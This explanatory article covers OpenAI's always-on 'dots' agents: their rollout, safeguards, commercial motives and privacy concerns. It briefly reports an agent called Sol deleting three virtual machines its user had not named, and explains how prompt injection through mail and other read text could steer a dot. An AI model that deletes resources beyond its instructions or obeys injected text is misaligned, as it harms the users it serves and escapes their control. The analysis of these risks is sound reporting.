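At DevDay on 29 September, OpenAI announced dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI presents each dot as a coloured, fuzzy character that the user can name. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot works on its own cloud computer with a browser, and OpenAI's plugins give it access to over 4,000 apps. The user can start a conversation in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack or Microsoft Teams without the dot losing context.

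In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot noticed that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two meals for delivery, with prices. After the user chose one, it prepared the order and waited for approval. Other demonstrations were closer to office work, such as updating a presentation after plans changed or rerunning a research analysis. ChatGPT Work could already do these jobs on request, but the dot also notices when they are needed.

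A dot doesn't always act as an always-on agent. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a user who asks a dot to keep watching an internet bill, which ChatGPT Work could do as a scheduled task. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people would think to schedule a task to track the price of something they had already bought.

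OpenAI first offered dots to Pro users outside most of Europe, Business Premium customers, and Enterprise accounts whose administrators turned them on. On 2 December, it extended them to Plus and Business Standard, made them available in Europe, and enabled them by default for Enterprise. By then, Meta and Anthropic had similar products. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) dates the launch of Meta's Muse to 8 September and the research preview of Anthropic's Claude Duet to 21 October, and reports that neither had reached European consumers.

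| | ChatGPT Work | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What can start a job | A request, a schedule or an event | The same, or something the dot notices |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer | Its own cloud computer |
| Plans in December 2026 | All plans on the desktop; Plus and higher on the web and phones | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise |

ChatGPT Work is still the agent for large, defined jobs, and unlike dots, it is available to Free and Go users. But OpenAI is giving dots more prominence, with their own tab in the bottom bar of the redesigned phone app.

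### When the agent chooses the job

Finding work is a different skill from doing it, and even a small error rate can make the results much less useful. As an invented example, suppose a dot reads 100 messages a day, two of which need action. It spots both but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98. The user then gets about seven alerts a day, only two of them useful, and over 100 false alarms in 22 working days. If the dot wrongly flags only 1%, about two alerts in three are useful. Most messages in a normal mailbox need no action, so a dot has to be very good at ignoring them.

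It is also harder to tell when an always-on agent has gone beyond what its user asked for. When Sol deleted three virtual machines that its user had not named, anyone could compare the deletion with the instruction. A user who has given a dot no instruction about televisions can only ask whether they would have expected a refund request. Some users will find such initiative helpful, and others will find it annoying.

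OpenAI's main answer is to restrict what a dot may do by itself. When it announced dots, it said that background research the user hadn't asked for would be limited to read-only tools. Users can also write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and the user must always do some tasks, such as changing a password, themselves.

These limits would have prevented a dot from deleting anything during its background research. They do less against prompt injection, because hostile instructions arrive in the text an agent reads. A dot that looks through a mailbox all day will read more text from strangers than an agent that opens it once to find a restaurant's message. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a conversation about a meeting time. Anyone in that conversation would then know where to email the dot.

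In December, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites and make purchases. With permission, they can use passwords from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can have them pay through ChatGPT Wallet, and the user approves each purchase.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced dots less than a day after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Dots ran on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, which the delay didn't concern, but OpenAI still gave its agents more independence in the same week that it judged a newer model unready.

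### Why companies build agents that run longer

OpenAI says it wants to help people with their "most ambitious work". An agent can save the most time on long jobs, but only if it succeeds at them often enough.

There are also commercial reasons. Programming is a small part of all desk work, so a company with a good programming agent can find many more customers outside software. Geri told Reuters that the model's ability to code could "solve problems across every industry". Reuters added that selling to companies earns more than selling to consumers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible stock market listings.

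Longer runs also use more tokens, though OpenAI doesn't always profit from that. In the earlier cost example, doubling the number of steps in the budget job nearly tripled its price. A company that pays by the token would pay OpenAI the difference, but a Plus subscriber still within the monthly allowance would pay nothing extra, and OpenAI would bear the additional computing cost.

The release of dots fits this account. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI started with Pro subscribers because dots need a lot of computing power and because it wanted to learn how people used them. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, said that more efficient models had let OpenAI offer them on cheaper plans. If long runs on a flat subscription were profitable in themselves, OpenAI would have had little reason to wait. It plans to start charging Enterprise customers for dots on 14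 January 2027, after a free period, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026).

Keeping customers may matter more than selling tokens. Meta's Muse can watch eBay listings and flag missed emails for free where it is available. Keverenge thinks ChatGPT Plus makes more sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT, because a dot can use what ChatGPT remembers about that work. An agent that has spent a year learning a user's habits is harder to replace than one that has only finished one spreadsheet. Ortiz thinks OpenAI offers companies the free period in the hope that they will "become hooked".

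Thibault Sottiaux, who by October led both ChatGPT and Codex, expects agents to take most actions on the internet, according to *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026), nextbigwhat's summary of a podcast interview. If he is right, whoever runs the agents will influence which shops and services people use, which would be a strong reason to build always-on agents even at a loss.

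### Do people want to hand over this much?

Most people may not give an agent the access it needs. The campaign group Privacy International warns in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that agents risk "a sea change in privacy and security", and that the data they collect will attract people who want to exploit it. The group also examines OpenAI's early assurance that "you're always in control".

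With an on-request agent, that assurance has a fairly clear meaning, because the user opens certain files for a certain job and approves the important steps. A dot has to read first to find out whether there is a job. It asks the user to approve the television refund, but not the search through the receipts that came before it. Users can choose which apps to connect, but a dot that can see only a calendar will never find the cheaper television, so the most cautious users will benefit least.

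According to nextbigwhat's summary, Sottiaux replied that OpenAI invests heavily in safety, and that most of its investment in the systems it offers to developers goes into safety rather than new abilities. That spending is a sign that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but users can't tell from it how often a dot will misuse a mailbox.

The other doubt is that agents are too much trouble to use. In *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature*, TechRadar's reviewer liked the reminders and monitoring but pointed out that scheduled tasks "require your input to begin with". People have to know what an agent can do, think of a suitable job and describe it well. Sottiaux thinks this is temporary. He expects agents like dots to learn a user's goals from feedback, so that nobody has to configure them by hand.

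Ortiz's experience supports him. She was a sceptic who had rarely found a helpful use for an agent. Then she opened the dots tab on her phone, set one up without further instructions, and soon got observations that "honestly amazed" her. She doesn't describe them, and a technology reporter may be less worried about access than most people. Still, her account suggests that she had rarely found agents helpful because she didn't know what to ask for.

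The December release makes the two doubts easier to tell apart. Plus subscribers can now find dots in the main menu and pay nothing extra, so price and setup deter them less. If many of them create a dot but refuse to connect a mailbox, reluctance to give it access is the bigger obstacle. If they connect a mailbox but ignore the alerts, the dot is choosing the wrong jobs. OpenAI has data on both but hasn't published it.
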